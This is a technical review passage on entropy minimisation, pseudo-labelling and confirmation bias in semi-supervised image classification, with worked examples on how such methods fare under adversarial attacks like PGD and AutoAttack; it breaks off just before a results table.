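# Pseudo-labelling, label sharpening and entropy minimisation in semi-supervised learning, and how they fare under adversarial attack

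## Learning from unlabelled data, and what an adversarial attack is

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small number of labelled examples and a large number of unlabelled ones. Its appeal is mostly economic, because a person has to label each photograph, web page or medical scan, whereas the raw inputs often cost next to nothing. Many semi-supervised methods learn from the unlabelled inputs by rewarding the classifier for confident predictions on them. Some penalise uncertainty directly, some train on labels that the model itself assigns (pseudo-labels), and some artificially raise the confidence of the model's predictions before training on them (label sharpening).

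Researchers developed these methods to raise accuracy on ordinary test images. An adversarial attack is a harsher test, in which someone alters each image very slightly in a way calculated to make the classifier err. A method can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail completely on the altered ones.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, define the semi-supervised task with n labelled pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input such as an image and y is its class, and ñ unlabelled inputs from the same source. The goal is to find parameters θ for a classifier that makes few errors on new inputs. Usually about 1 to 10% of the data is labelled, according to Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020) in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

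### Logits, probabilities and losses

A neural classifier produces one real number per class, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a three-class model classifies a photograph of a cat, and a slight change to the photograph swaps the model's two highest logits.

| | cat | dog | horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, original photograph | 2 | 1 | 0 |
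| Probabilities p | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Logits, altered photograph | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities q | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

Adding the same number to all three logits does not change the probabilities. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.99995 but leaves the decision unchanged.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. For an example with true class y, it equals −log p_y, which is 0.41 for the original photograph (using natural logarithms). If the label had been "horse", the loss would have been 2.41. Cross-entropy also works with soft targets, which spread probability over several classes. For a target distribution t, the loss is −Σ tᵢ log pᵢ.

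Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how uncertain a prediction is. Here it is 0.83, on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to log 3 ≈ 1.10 for three equal probabilities. The formula doesn't use labels, so one can compute entropy for any unlabelled image, and entropy minimisation uses it as a training objective.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are identical. Between the two predictions in the table it is 0.42. The cross-entropy of q against the soft target p equals the entropy of p plus this divergence, which here is 0.83 + 0.42 = 1.25. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ, though they happen to agree in this example.

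### When unlabelled data can help

Unlabelled inputs show only where the data lie. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) state in *Semi-Supervised Learning* that, for unlabelled data to help, the distribution of the inputs must carry information about the classes. If it does not, semi-supervised learning brings no gain and may even lower the classifier's accuracy.

The most common way to meet this condition is the cluster assumption, that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, though one class may occupy several clusters. Equivalently, the decision boundary should lie where data are sparse. Chapelle and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten zeros and ones. A digit on the boundary would look like a very elongated zero, and people seldom write zeros that way. So if a classifier's boundary cuts through a dense cluster of unlabelled digits, it is probably in the wrong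 place, and we can detect this without more labels.

Consistency regularisation builds on the same idea. It trains the model to give the same prediction for an input x and an altered version x̂ by penalising the distance between the two predictions, often measured as mean squared difference or KL divergence. In the cat example, the KL penalty would be 0.42. As Ouali and colleagues explain, the penalty pushes the boundary away from the unlabelled points, because near a boundary even a small alteration can change the prediction. How well this works depends heavily on the alteration, which may be random noise, a shifted crop or, as in virtual adversarial training, the small change that most disturbs the model's own prediction.

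Three image collections recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, taken from the far larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection and labelled by hand. CIFAR-100 has the same format with 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of photographed digits, with about 73,000 training images and another 531,000 in an extra set. In the standard semi-supervised experiment, researchers ignore most of a collection's labels. This is convenient, but it can make results look slightly better than they would in practice, because the "unlabelled" images come from the same source as the labelled ones, and outside the laboratory they may not.

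### Small changes chosen to cause errors

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of attack-resistant image classifiers, gives definitions that most of the field shares. It calls a change δ to an image x a successful adversarial perturbation if the classifier assigns x + δ to a wrong class and δ belongs to a fixed set of allowed changes. This set must be small enough that the true class stays the same. It usually contains every δ whose size is at most some bound ε. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

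The standard ℓ∞ bound for CIFAR images is 8/255, or about 0.031. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range from 0 to 1. Under this bound, the attacker can shift all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR image at once, each by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. The standard ℓ2 bound is 0.5. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over the image can shift each value by only about 2.3 levels, but the attacker may also concentrate the change on a few values.

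*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such faint changes matter. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the bound on each input stays fixed. Random noise has less effect because its contributions tend to cancel. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on images with random noise of the same size reduced this error only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

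The linear argument also shows why the cluster assumption alone gives no protection against adversarial attack. A decision boundary can run through a region where natural images almost never fall and still pass within 8/255 of many natural images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, while clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. This gives only an upper bound, because the attack may miss a perturbation that would cause an error.

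### From a single gradient step to AutoAttack

Most of the attacks below assume a fully informed attacker, who has the network and its parameters and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker computes the loss for the true class, finds for each colour value whether an increase or a decrease would raise that loss, and moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

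x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This is the worst possible ℓ∞ perturbation for a linear model. But a deep network's loss curves within the allowed region, so a single long step can overshoot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the long step with many short ones. It starts from a random point within the allowed region, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves any value outside the region back to the nearest permitted one, and repeats. Despite its name, it increases the loss. PGD proved stronger than FGSM against a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained to resist perturbations of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness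 by at least ten points.

Too few steps are one source of overestimates. A subtler one is gradient masking, where a model gives gradient-based attacks nothing useful to follow although harmful perturbations exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how mere confidence can produce it. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

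∇ₓ L = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

For the cat photograph, the weights are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying all the logits by ten shrinks every weight to at most 0.00005 in size. With a large enough multiplier, computer arithmetic rounds the whole gradient to zero and PGD stops changing the image, even though the decision boundary has not moved. Several semi-supervised methods train models to be confident, so there is particular reason to suspect this failure in their case.

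Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such mistakes harder. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy
- the same procedure with a loss based on a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling cannot alter
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients

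An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. In the cat example, the ratio in the second attack is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when the logits are ten times larger.

One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy still had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Two years earlier, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had found that seven of nine defences from a single leading conference relied on some form of masked gradients. Robust accuracies from before 2020, or from PGD alone, are therefore likely to be too high.

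### Adversarial training and TRADES

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch, the procedure runs PGD against the current network and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. The attack used in training has to be reasonably strong. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on large FGSM perturbations overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

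TRADES, a variant by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from a decomposition. The robust error equals the ordinary error plus the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push across. The loss has one term for each part:

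L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y(x) + β · max over allowed x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises the largest change in the prediction that an allowed perturbation can cause. (Some papers reverse the two distributions in the KL term; Carmon and colleagues use the order given here and report that the released TRADES code does too.) The search for x′ has to start slightly away from x, because at x the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

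The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues obtained 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under twenty-step PGD with β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with β = 6. AutoAttack later put the second model's robust accuracy at 53.08%. Low values of β can also produce masked gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 models with β = 3 that differed only in their random seed. One scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, about half the first model's score.

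Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary classifiers, but the gap has narrowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) includes 98 CIFAR-10 models from the *RobustBench* leaderboard for the 8/255 bound. The most robust of these reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

In TRADES, the label y appears only in the first term of the loss, which makes the method useful for semi-supervised learning. The second term compares two of the model's predictions with each other, so unlabelled data can help to estimate it, as Zhang and colleagues note. This term is in effect consistency regularisation against the worst allowed alteration. On its own, it can be minimised by a useless classifier that gives every image the same answer and so never changes its prediction. In a two-class example in the TRADES paper, such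 a classifier has a boundary error of zero and is wrong half the time. Training therefore still needs something to tell the classes apart, and using the full loss on an unlabelled image requires obtaining a label for it.

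## Entropy minimisation: the principle and its limits

Entropy minimisation adds to the usual loss a penalty on the entropy of the model's predictions for unlabelled images, so the model can learn from an image without first assigning it to a class. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) derives the penalty from a statistical argument. Two of the method's three main weaknesses come from assumptions in that derivation.

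### Why unlabelled data drop out of the likelihood

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a classifier, picks the parameters θ under which the observed labels are most probable. Grandvalet and Bengio write it in a form that also covers missing labels. Let S be the set of classes that an example could belong to, as far as the labeller knows. The example then contributes

log Σ pₖ(x), summed over the classes k in S

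For a labelled example, S contains only the true class y, and the contribution is log p_y(x), the negative cross-entropy. For an unlabelled example, S contains every class, so the probabilities sum to one and the contribution is log 1 = 0. If the cat photograph had no label, the sum would be 0.665 + 0.245 + 0.090 = 1, and it would still be 1 under any other parameters. The unlabelled data therefore do not affect θ.

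This reasoning assumes that a missing label reveals nothing about the class. Grandvalet and Bengio, in their later chapter for the book by Chapelle and colleagues, give opinion polls as an exception, because people who refuse to answer may be hiding an opinion they are ashamed of.

Generative models avoid the problem by modelling the inputs as well as the labels. An unlabelled image then contributes log p(x), which does depend on the parameters. But a model of images needs far more parameters than a model of labels given images, and a wrong assumption about the images can spoil the classifier. Grandvalet and Bengio kept the simpler, discriminative model, which predicts only the labels. They had to supply the link between inputs and labels themselves, as a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which parameters are plausible.

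### From class overlap to a training objective

No prior suits every problem, so they looked for one that fits the cases where unlabelled data are known to help. Classical statistics offered a clue. Suppose two classes have known input densities p₁ and p₂, and only the share π of the first class is unknown. The information that one unlabelled example carries about π is

I(π) = ∫ (p₁(x) − p₂(x))² / (π p₁(x) + (1 − π) p₂(x)) dx

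The Fisher information that an unlabelled example carries about the class prior π ranges from zero, when both classes produce the same inputs, to 1/(π(1 − π)), the same as for a labelled example, when the classes never overlap. Unlabelled data are therefore most informative when the classes are well separated.

Grandvalet and Bengio measured class overlap with the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the class once the input is known. It is near zero for well-separated classes and highest when the class is independent of the input.

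The next step turns "we expect little overlap" into a prior. Many priors give the conditional entropy some small average value c. The maximum entropy principle picks the one that assumes least beyond that constraint (its name refers to the entropy of the prior, which has nothing to do with the entropy of the predictions):

p(θ) ∝ exp(−λH(Y|X))

The positive constant λ depends on c. If λ = 10, parameters that give a conditional entropy of 0.2 are e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as parameters that give 0.5.

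Computing H(Y|X) exactly would require the distribution of the inputs, and a discriminative model has none. Grandvalet and Bengio replaced the average over all possible inputs with the average over the unlabelled examples at hand. Adding the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood, and absorbing constant factors into λ, gives the final objective:

maximise over θ: Σ log p_y(x) over labelled examples + λ Σ Σₖ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x) over unlabelled examples

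Most later papers use this objective with the signs reversed, minimising the cross-entropy on the labelled data plus λ times the entropy on the unlabelled data.

*Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy*, an earlier report by the same pair, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), explains the second term differently, using the KL divergence from a prediction p to the uniform distribution over K classes. This divergence equals log K − H(p), so minimising entropy pushes predictions away from uniformity. According to the report, the penalty drives probabilities towards 0 and 1, "toward over-confidence", and the objective is suitable for choosing a class but gives biased probabilities.

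### Self-training as the case λ = 1

Self-training is an older procedure in which a model labels the examples it is confident about, trains on those labels, and repeats. Grandvalet and Bengio identify it with their objective at λ = 1. The connection is easiest to see if we give each unlabelled example a target distribution t and minimise

−Σ tₖ log pₖ − (1 − λ) H(t)

Setting t equal to the prediction p gives H(p) − (1 − λ)H(p) = λH(p), the entropy penalty. But one can also hold p fixed and choose the best t, which makes tₖ proportional to pₖ raised to the power 1/(1 − λ). The model then trains on t as if it were a label, and the two steps alternate. For the cat photograph, the targets would be:

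| λ | cat | dog | horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 (limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0 the target equals the prediction, so training on it changes nothing. At λ = 1 the term that favours spread-out targets disappears, and the best target is a hard label for the top class, as in self-training.

However, the match is looser than the original paper suggests. A hard label for the top class gives a loss of −log max pₖ, which is 0.41 for the cat photograph, while the Shannon entropy is 0.83. In *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) describe this loss as the Rényi entropy of infinite order. Both entropies are zero for a fully confident prediction and log K for a uniform one. In this sense, pseudo-labelling, the modern form of self-training, is a form of entropy minimisation.

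According to Grandvalet and Bengio, keeping λ below 1 limits the influence of the unlabelled data, and raising it slowly from zero helps the optimiser avoid poor solutions. The optimiser can settle on such solutions because the entropy term removes the concavity that makes ordinary logistic regression easy to fit. The number of local optima tends to grow with λ and with the amount of unlabelled data.

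### The gradient with two classes

With two classes, a single logit z determines the prediction: p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the first class and 1 − p for the second. The derivative of the entropy with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

| z | p | Entropy | dH/dz | Cross-entropy gradient if the label is the first class |
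|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.692 | −0.025 | −0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | −0.197 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | −0.136 | −0.047 |

Gradient descent moves z against the sign of the derivative, so a positive z grows and a negative z becomes more negative. Minimising entropy therefore pushes each prediction towards the class it already favours, whatever the true class is. If an image with z = 1 belongs to the second class, the entropy term makes the error worse, and its gradient is just as large as if the prediction were correct.

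In binary classification, the gradient of the entropy loss with respect to the logit z is almost zero for an undecided prediction. Its magnitude peaks near z = 1.54 (p = 0.82), then shrinks more slowly than the gradient from a labelled example. At z = 3, an unlabelled example produces a gradient almost three times as large as a correctly classified labelled one.

Entropy minimisation only reinforces the predictions a classifier already favours, but it can still improve the classifier because all the predictions share the same parameters. Suppose a straight boundary cuts through a cluster, with 80% of its points on one side and 20% on the other. The points on each side push the boundary away from themselves. The larger group usually pushes harder, so the boundary moves through the smaller group and out of the cluster. If the cluster assumption holds and the larger group was on the correct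 side, the other 20% are now classified correctly too.

For linear classifiers, Grandvalet and Bengio prove a stronger result in their chapter of the book edited by Chapelle and colleagues. If a straight boundary can separate the labelled examples, then as the cap on the size of the weights goes to infinity, the best solution approaches the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest example, labelled or unlabelled. Entropy minimisation then does much the same as a semi-supervised support vector machine, which looks for that boundary directly. The theorem concerns the global optimum, which an optimiser may not find.

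### The first experiments

Grandvalet and Bengio tested the penalty on logistic regression, a linear classifier. Their artificial data had 50 dimensions and two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud with unit variance. They varied the distance between the clouds to set the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach, to values between 1% and 20%. They used 50, 100 or 200 labelled examples and between 1 and 100 times as many unlabelled ones. They drew ten training sets for each of the 75 set-ups and tested on 10,000 points.

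The main comparison was with a generative model of two Gaussians, fitted with expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing the missing labels and refitting the Gaussians. EM started from the true parameters, which gave the generative model a generous advantage.

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, labelled data only | 14.9% |
| Generative model fitted with EM | 15.6% |
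| Logistic regression with entropy penalty | 14.1% |
| Logistic regression, all labels known | 10.4% |
| Bayes error | 7.7% |

On average, the entropy penalty recovered 0.8 of the 4.5 points lost to missing labels. The gain was concentrated in set-ups with well-separated classes, as the theory predicts. With 50 labels and a Bayes error of about 5%, increasing the number of unlabelled examples from 50 to 1,500 reduced the error from 10.8% to 8.3%. The generative model was correct for these data but had to estimate a full 50 × 50 covariance matrix, and it outperformed the entropy penalty only when unlabelled examples outnumbered labelled ones by about 100 to 1.

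In a second test, 2% of the points in each class came from a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 in every dimension. These outliers made the generative model worse than plain logistic regression at every sample size. Extra unlabelled data first helped the generative model and then harmed it, whereas the classifier with the entropy penalty kept improving. With 50 labels, its error fell from 8.5% to 6.6% as the unlabelled set grew from 50 to 1,500.

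The results on real images were less impressive. The task was to recognise seven facial expressions in 375 greyscale photographs, with labels for a tenth of them, or about five per expression. The error was 52.0 ± 1.9% with the entropy penalty and 53.6 ± 1.3% without it, so the difference is about as large as the uncertainty. People misclassify about 20% of the same photographs.

### When clusters and classes disagree

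Another artificial test deliberately broke the cluster assumption. The data still came from two Gaussian clouds, but an example now belonged to the first class if its second coordinate exceeded its first, so the correct boundary ran through the middle of both clouds. The generative model's error rose steadily as unlabelled data was added. The classifier with the entropy penalty did about as well as one trained only on the labelled data.

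This robustness came from the tuning of λ, not from the entropy penalty itself. Grandvalet and Bengio chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the labelled examples in turn and picks the setting that best predicts the held-out examples. It selected values close to zero, which effectively switched the penalty off. Cross-validation needs enough labels to detect the harm, but semi-supervised learning is meant for problems with few. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, found that validation sets of realistic size are too small to compare methods and settings reliably.

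Even with plenty of labels, the entropy penalty distorts probabilities wherever classes overlap. Schmutz and colleagues trained a small neural network on 25,000 labelled and 25,000 unlabelled points from two slightly overlapping uniform distributions on a line. Trained on the labelled points alone, the network learned the true class probabilities. With the penalty at λ = 1, it underestimated the probability of one class throughout the overlap.

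More data would not fix this. The expected value of the objective is the true risk plus λ times the expected entropy, and the entropy term does not shrink as the sample grows unless λ shrinks too. With λ = 1 and both terms averaged over many examples, a flexible model minimises the objective by predicting 0.82 for inputs that belong to the first class with probability 0.6, so it still chooses the right class but is overconfident.

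Schmutz and colleagues propose to subtract the same penalty on the labelled data:

cross-entropy on labelled data + λ (mean entropy on unlabelled data − mean entropy on labelled data)

If the labels are missing purely at random, the two entropies have the same expected value and the bias cancels. The objective then rewards the model for being as confident about unlabelled examples as about labelled ones, not for being more confident about everything. On the overlapping distributions, this version learned the true probabilities.

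### Collapse to one class

Like the consistency term in TRADES, the entropy penalty has a useless optimum, because a classifier that assigns every image to "cat" with complete certainty has zero entropy. In semi-supervised learning, only the labelled examples discourage this solution, and their effect is weak if they are few and λ is large.

The risk of collapse is clearest in test-time adaptation, where a trained model adjusts itself to new data without labels to prevent it. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) took a network trained to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from others by minimising entropy. They also adapted an ImageNet classifier, which distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object, to images with artificial fog.

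| New data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Foggy images | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Entropy minimisation brought the predictions closer to the true class balance when the initial skew was mild, but when it was strong, the skew grew until almost all predictions fell in one class. In the strongly skewed case, more than half of the tumour images were already classified as normal tissue before adaptation began. Adaptation then tightened the merged group as if it were a single cluster. This is the effect of the two-class gradient on a whole dataset, where a misclassified majority draws the remaining images into the same error.

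To correct this, they divide each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the share of images currently assigned to the same class. With two classes split 85/15, each image in the larger group gets a weight of 0.59 and each image in the smaller group 3.33, so the larger group no longer dominates the update. In their experiments, this prevented collapse and matched or beat the best existing methods.

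The more common remedy is a balancing term. It rewards high entropy in the average prediction p̄ over a batch of images, while the main penalty still demands low entropy for each image:

minimise: mean of H(p) over the images − μ H(p̄)

Suppose a model classifies two images into two classes. If it confidently assigns both to the same class, both entropies are zero. If it confidently assigns one to each class, the individual entropies are still zero but H(p̄) rises to log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the balanced solution scores better.

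*ProtoGCD* (2025), a method for sorting unlabelled images into known and new categories, uses this term, and the paper proves that it amounts to a uniform prior over the classes. A uniform prior is sensible for CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common, but poor for diagnosing a disease that affects one patient in a hundred.

The weight μ must also be chosen carefully. In the experiments of *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views to Clusters* (2021), collapse occurred whenever the term was missing or its weight fell below a threshold, while a large fixed weight kept the network from learning more complex features, so the method varies the weight during training. Partial collapse can remain even when the average prediction is perfectly balanced. *The Arbitrary-Placement Problem in Entropy-Minimizing Selection, and a Residual-Entropy Formulation* (2026) cites a family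 of image models in which redundant clusters persisted although the average prediction matched the prescribed distribution.

### Confidence only at the data points

The remaining weakness comes from averaging over the available examples instead of over all inputs. Grandvalet and Bengio warned that this approximation "breaks down for wiggly functions" that change abruptly between data points.

A model can have low entropy at every unlabelled training input and much higher entropy on average elsewhere. For example, if the training inputs lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model's logit is z(x) = 5 cos(2πx), then z = 5 at every training input. The model is 99.3% certain there, and the entropy is 0.04 nats. Halfway between neighbouring inputs, it is just as certain of the opposite class. If future inputs are spread evenly along the line, their average entropy is about 0.23 nats, nearly six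 times the value at the training inputs. The decision boundary is also only a quarter of a unit from every training input.

For this reason Grandvalet and Bengio added a smoothness penalty with its own weight ν. In their logistic regressions the penalty was weight decay, which penalises large weights. Even a linear model needs some restraint like this, because it can lower its entropy by scaling up its logits (tenfold scaling reduces the entropy for the cat photograph from 0.83 to 0.0005). But a linear model's boundary is flat and cannot curve between data points, so the experiments on artificial data did not test the method against the failure described in the warning.

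Entropy minimisation can fail when the model is a neural network. Oliver and colleagues trained a small network on "two moons", a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points and a few labels. Several consistency methods found the gap between the crescents. With entropy minimisation, the boundary cut through the unlabelled data, and after 1,000 training steps the network was extremely confident at every point. Oliver and colleagues explain that a boundary wiggling around individual points achieves as low a loss as one that avoids both crescents, and that the network can reach such a solution just by enlarging its logits.

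*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) states as a theorem that, for any level of confidence and any rate of change, there is a classifier that is at least that confident at some point and whose output changes at least that fast right beside it. Training need not produce such a classifier, but its existence means that confidence alone does not imply robustness. The entropy penalty is measured only at the original image, and an adversarial perturbation moves the image away from that point.

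Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) applied this warning to deep networks in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They argue that without a limit on how fast the prediction can change near each example, the measured entropy is unreliable and the decision boundary can lie close to the training data even when that entropy is minimal. They set this limit with virtual adversarial training (VAT), the form of consistency regularisation that uses the small input change that most alters the prediction. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) adopts both the entropy and VAT penalties for the same reason.

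Shu and colleagues measured how much each penalty helped a network classify an unlabelled image collection using labels from another. The baseline trained the network to produce similar internal features for both collections.

| Labelled → unlabelled collection | Baseline | With entropy penalty | With entropy penalty and VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → handwritten digits | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
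| Handwritten digits → SVHN | 60.6% | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 (similar photographs) | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.3% |

These are clean accuracies. The entropy penalty helped in all three cases. VAT added as much or nearly as much in both digit tasks, but slightly reduced accuracy in the third. In ordinary semi-supervised learning, the entropy penalty contributes less once VAT is present. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Oliver and colleagues measured an error of 20.26% without unlabelled data, 13.86% with VAT, and 13.13% with VAT and the entropy penalty.

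## Pseudo-labels: training on the model's own decisions

Pseudo-labelling gives an unlabelled image a label, whereas the entropy penalty raises the model's confidence without assigning one. The model predicts a class for the image, and training then treats that class as if a person had supplied it. Schmutz and colleagues trace the idea to a pattern-recognition machine that Scudder described in 1965. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits Lee (2013) with first applying it to deep learning for images, in a short workshop paper called *Pseudo-Label*.

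### Lee's method

For each unlabelled image, Lee takes the class with the highest predicted probability as a hard target. The network then trains on labelled and unlabelled images together:

L = mean loss on labelled images + α(t) · mean loss on pseudo-labelled images

Lee recomputes the pseudo-labels from the current model at every parameter update, so they change as the model trains. A digit labelled "4" at one update may be labelled "9" at the next.

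The weight α(t) limits the damage from early mistakes. It stays at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), rises steadily to 3 by epoch 600, and stays there. According to Lee, setting the weight too high disturbs training even on the labelled images, and the model loses the benefit of the unlabelled images if it is too low.

Lee tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with a single hidden layer of 5,000 units. In some runs the network was first pre-trained without labels by learning to reconstruct partly erased digits. The table shows test errors in per cent and includes the manifold tangent classifier, a more complicated method, for comparison.

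| Method | 100 labels | 600 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 21.89 | 8.57 | 6.59 | 3.72 |
| With pseudo-labels | 16.15 | 5.03 | 4.30 | 2.80 |
| With pseudo-labels and pre-training | 10.49 | 4.01 | 3.46 | 2.69 |
| Manifold tangent classifier | 12.03 | 5.13 | 3.64 | 2.57 |

With 600 labels, pseudo-labels alone reduced errors by about 40%. However, Lee chose the training settings using another 1,000 labelled digits, so the runs with 100 and 600 labels used more labelled data for tuning than for training.

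Lee described the method as equivalent in effect to entropy minimisation, and measured the entropy to support this. With 600 labels, pseudo-labels lowered the average entropy from 0.035 to 0.007 on the unlabelled digits and from 0.032 to 0.011 on the test digits.

### A stronger push on undecided predictions

The two methods do lower the same quantity, but they push on different images. The loss on a pseudo-label is −log max pᵢ, the Rényi entropy of infinite order, which is also called the min-entropy. It can never exceed the Shannon entropy, which is a weighted average of the values −log pᵢ, because −log max pᵢ is the smallest of them. (The formula is exact for softmax outputs. Lee's networks had a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so it describes them only loosely.)

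With two classes, the gradient of the min-entropy is the same as the gradient from a true label for the favoured class. At z = 0.1, where the model is almost undecided, it is 19 times as large as the gradient of the Shannon entropy. The two gradients are equal at p ≈ 0.78, and above that the Shannon entropy has the larger one.

At z = −0.1 the pseudo-label is the other class, and its gradient is +0.475 instead of −0.475. A small change in the logit therefore reverses the direction of a large update.

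### Confirmation bias

If the first guess is wrong, training on it makes the model more certain of the error, which is called confirmation bias. Suppose an image belongs to the second class, but the model gives the first class a probability of 0.55. The table shows that probability over five rounds of training, where each round moves the logit by the size of the gradient.

| Round | With pseudo-labels | With entropy penalty |
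|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

At the start, one update with the correct label would have reversed the prediction, but after five rounds of pseudo-labelling it takes three. A real network also uses the same parameters for every image, so the error can spread to similar images, whose pseudo-labels then reinforce it. Correct labels can spread in the same way, which is why pseudo-labelling works.

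*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on CIFAR images. With soft pseudo-labels updated once per epoch, the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training. The paper proposed two main remedies.

The first is mixup, which blends two random images and their targets. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the target 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog", so the network has less reason to become extremely confident. The second is a minimum number of labelled images per batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100, a CIFAR-10 batch contains about one labelled image on average. Arazo and colleagues repeated the labelled images often enough to put at least 16 in every batch. The validation errors, in per cent, were:

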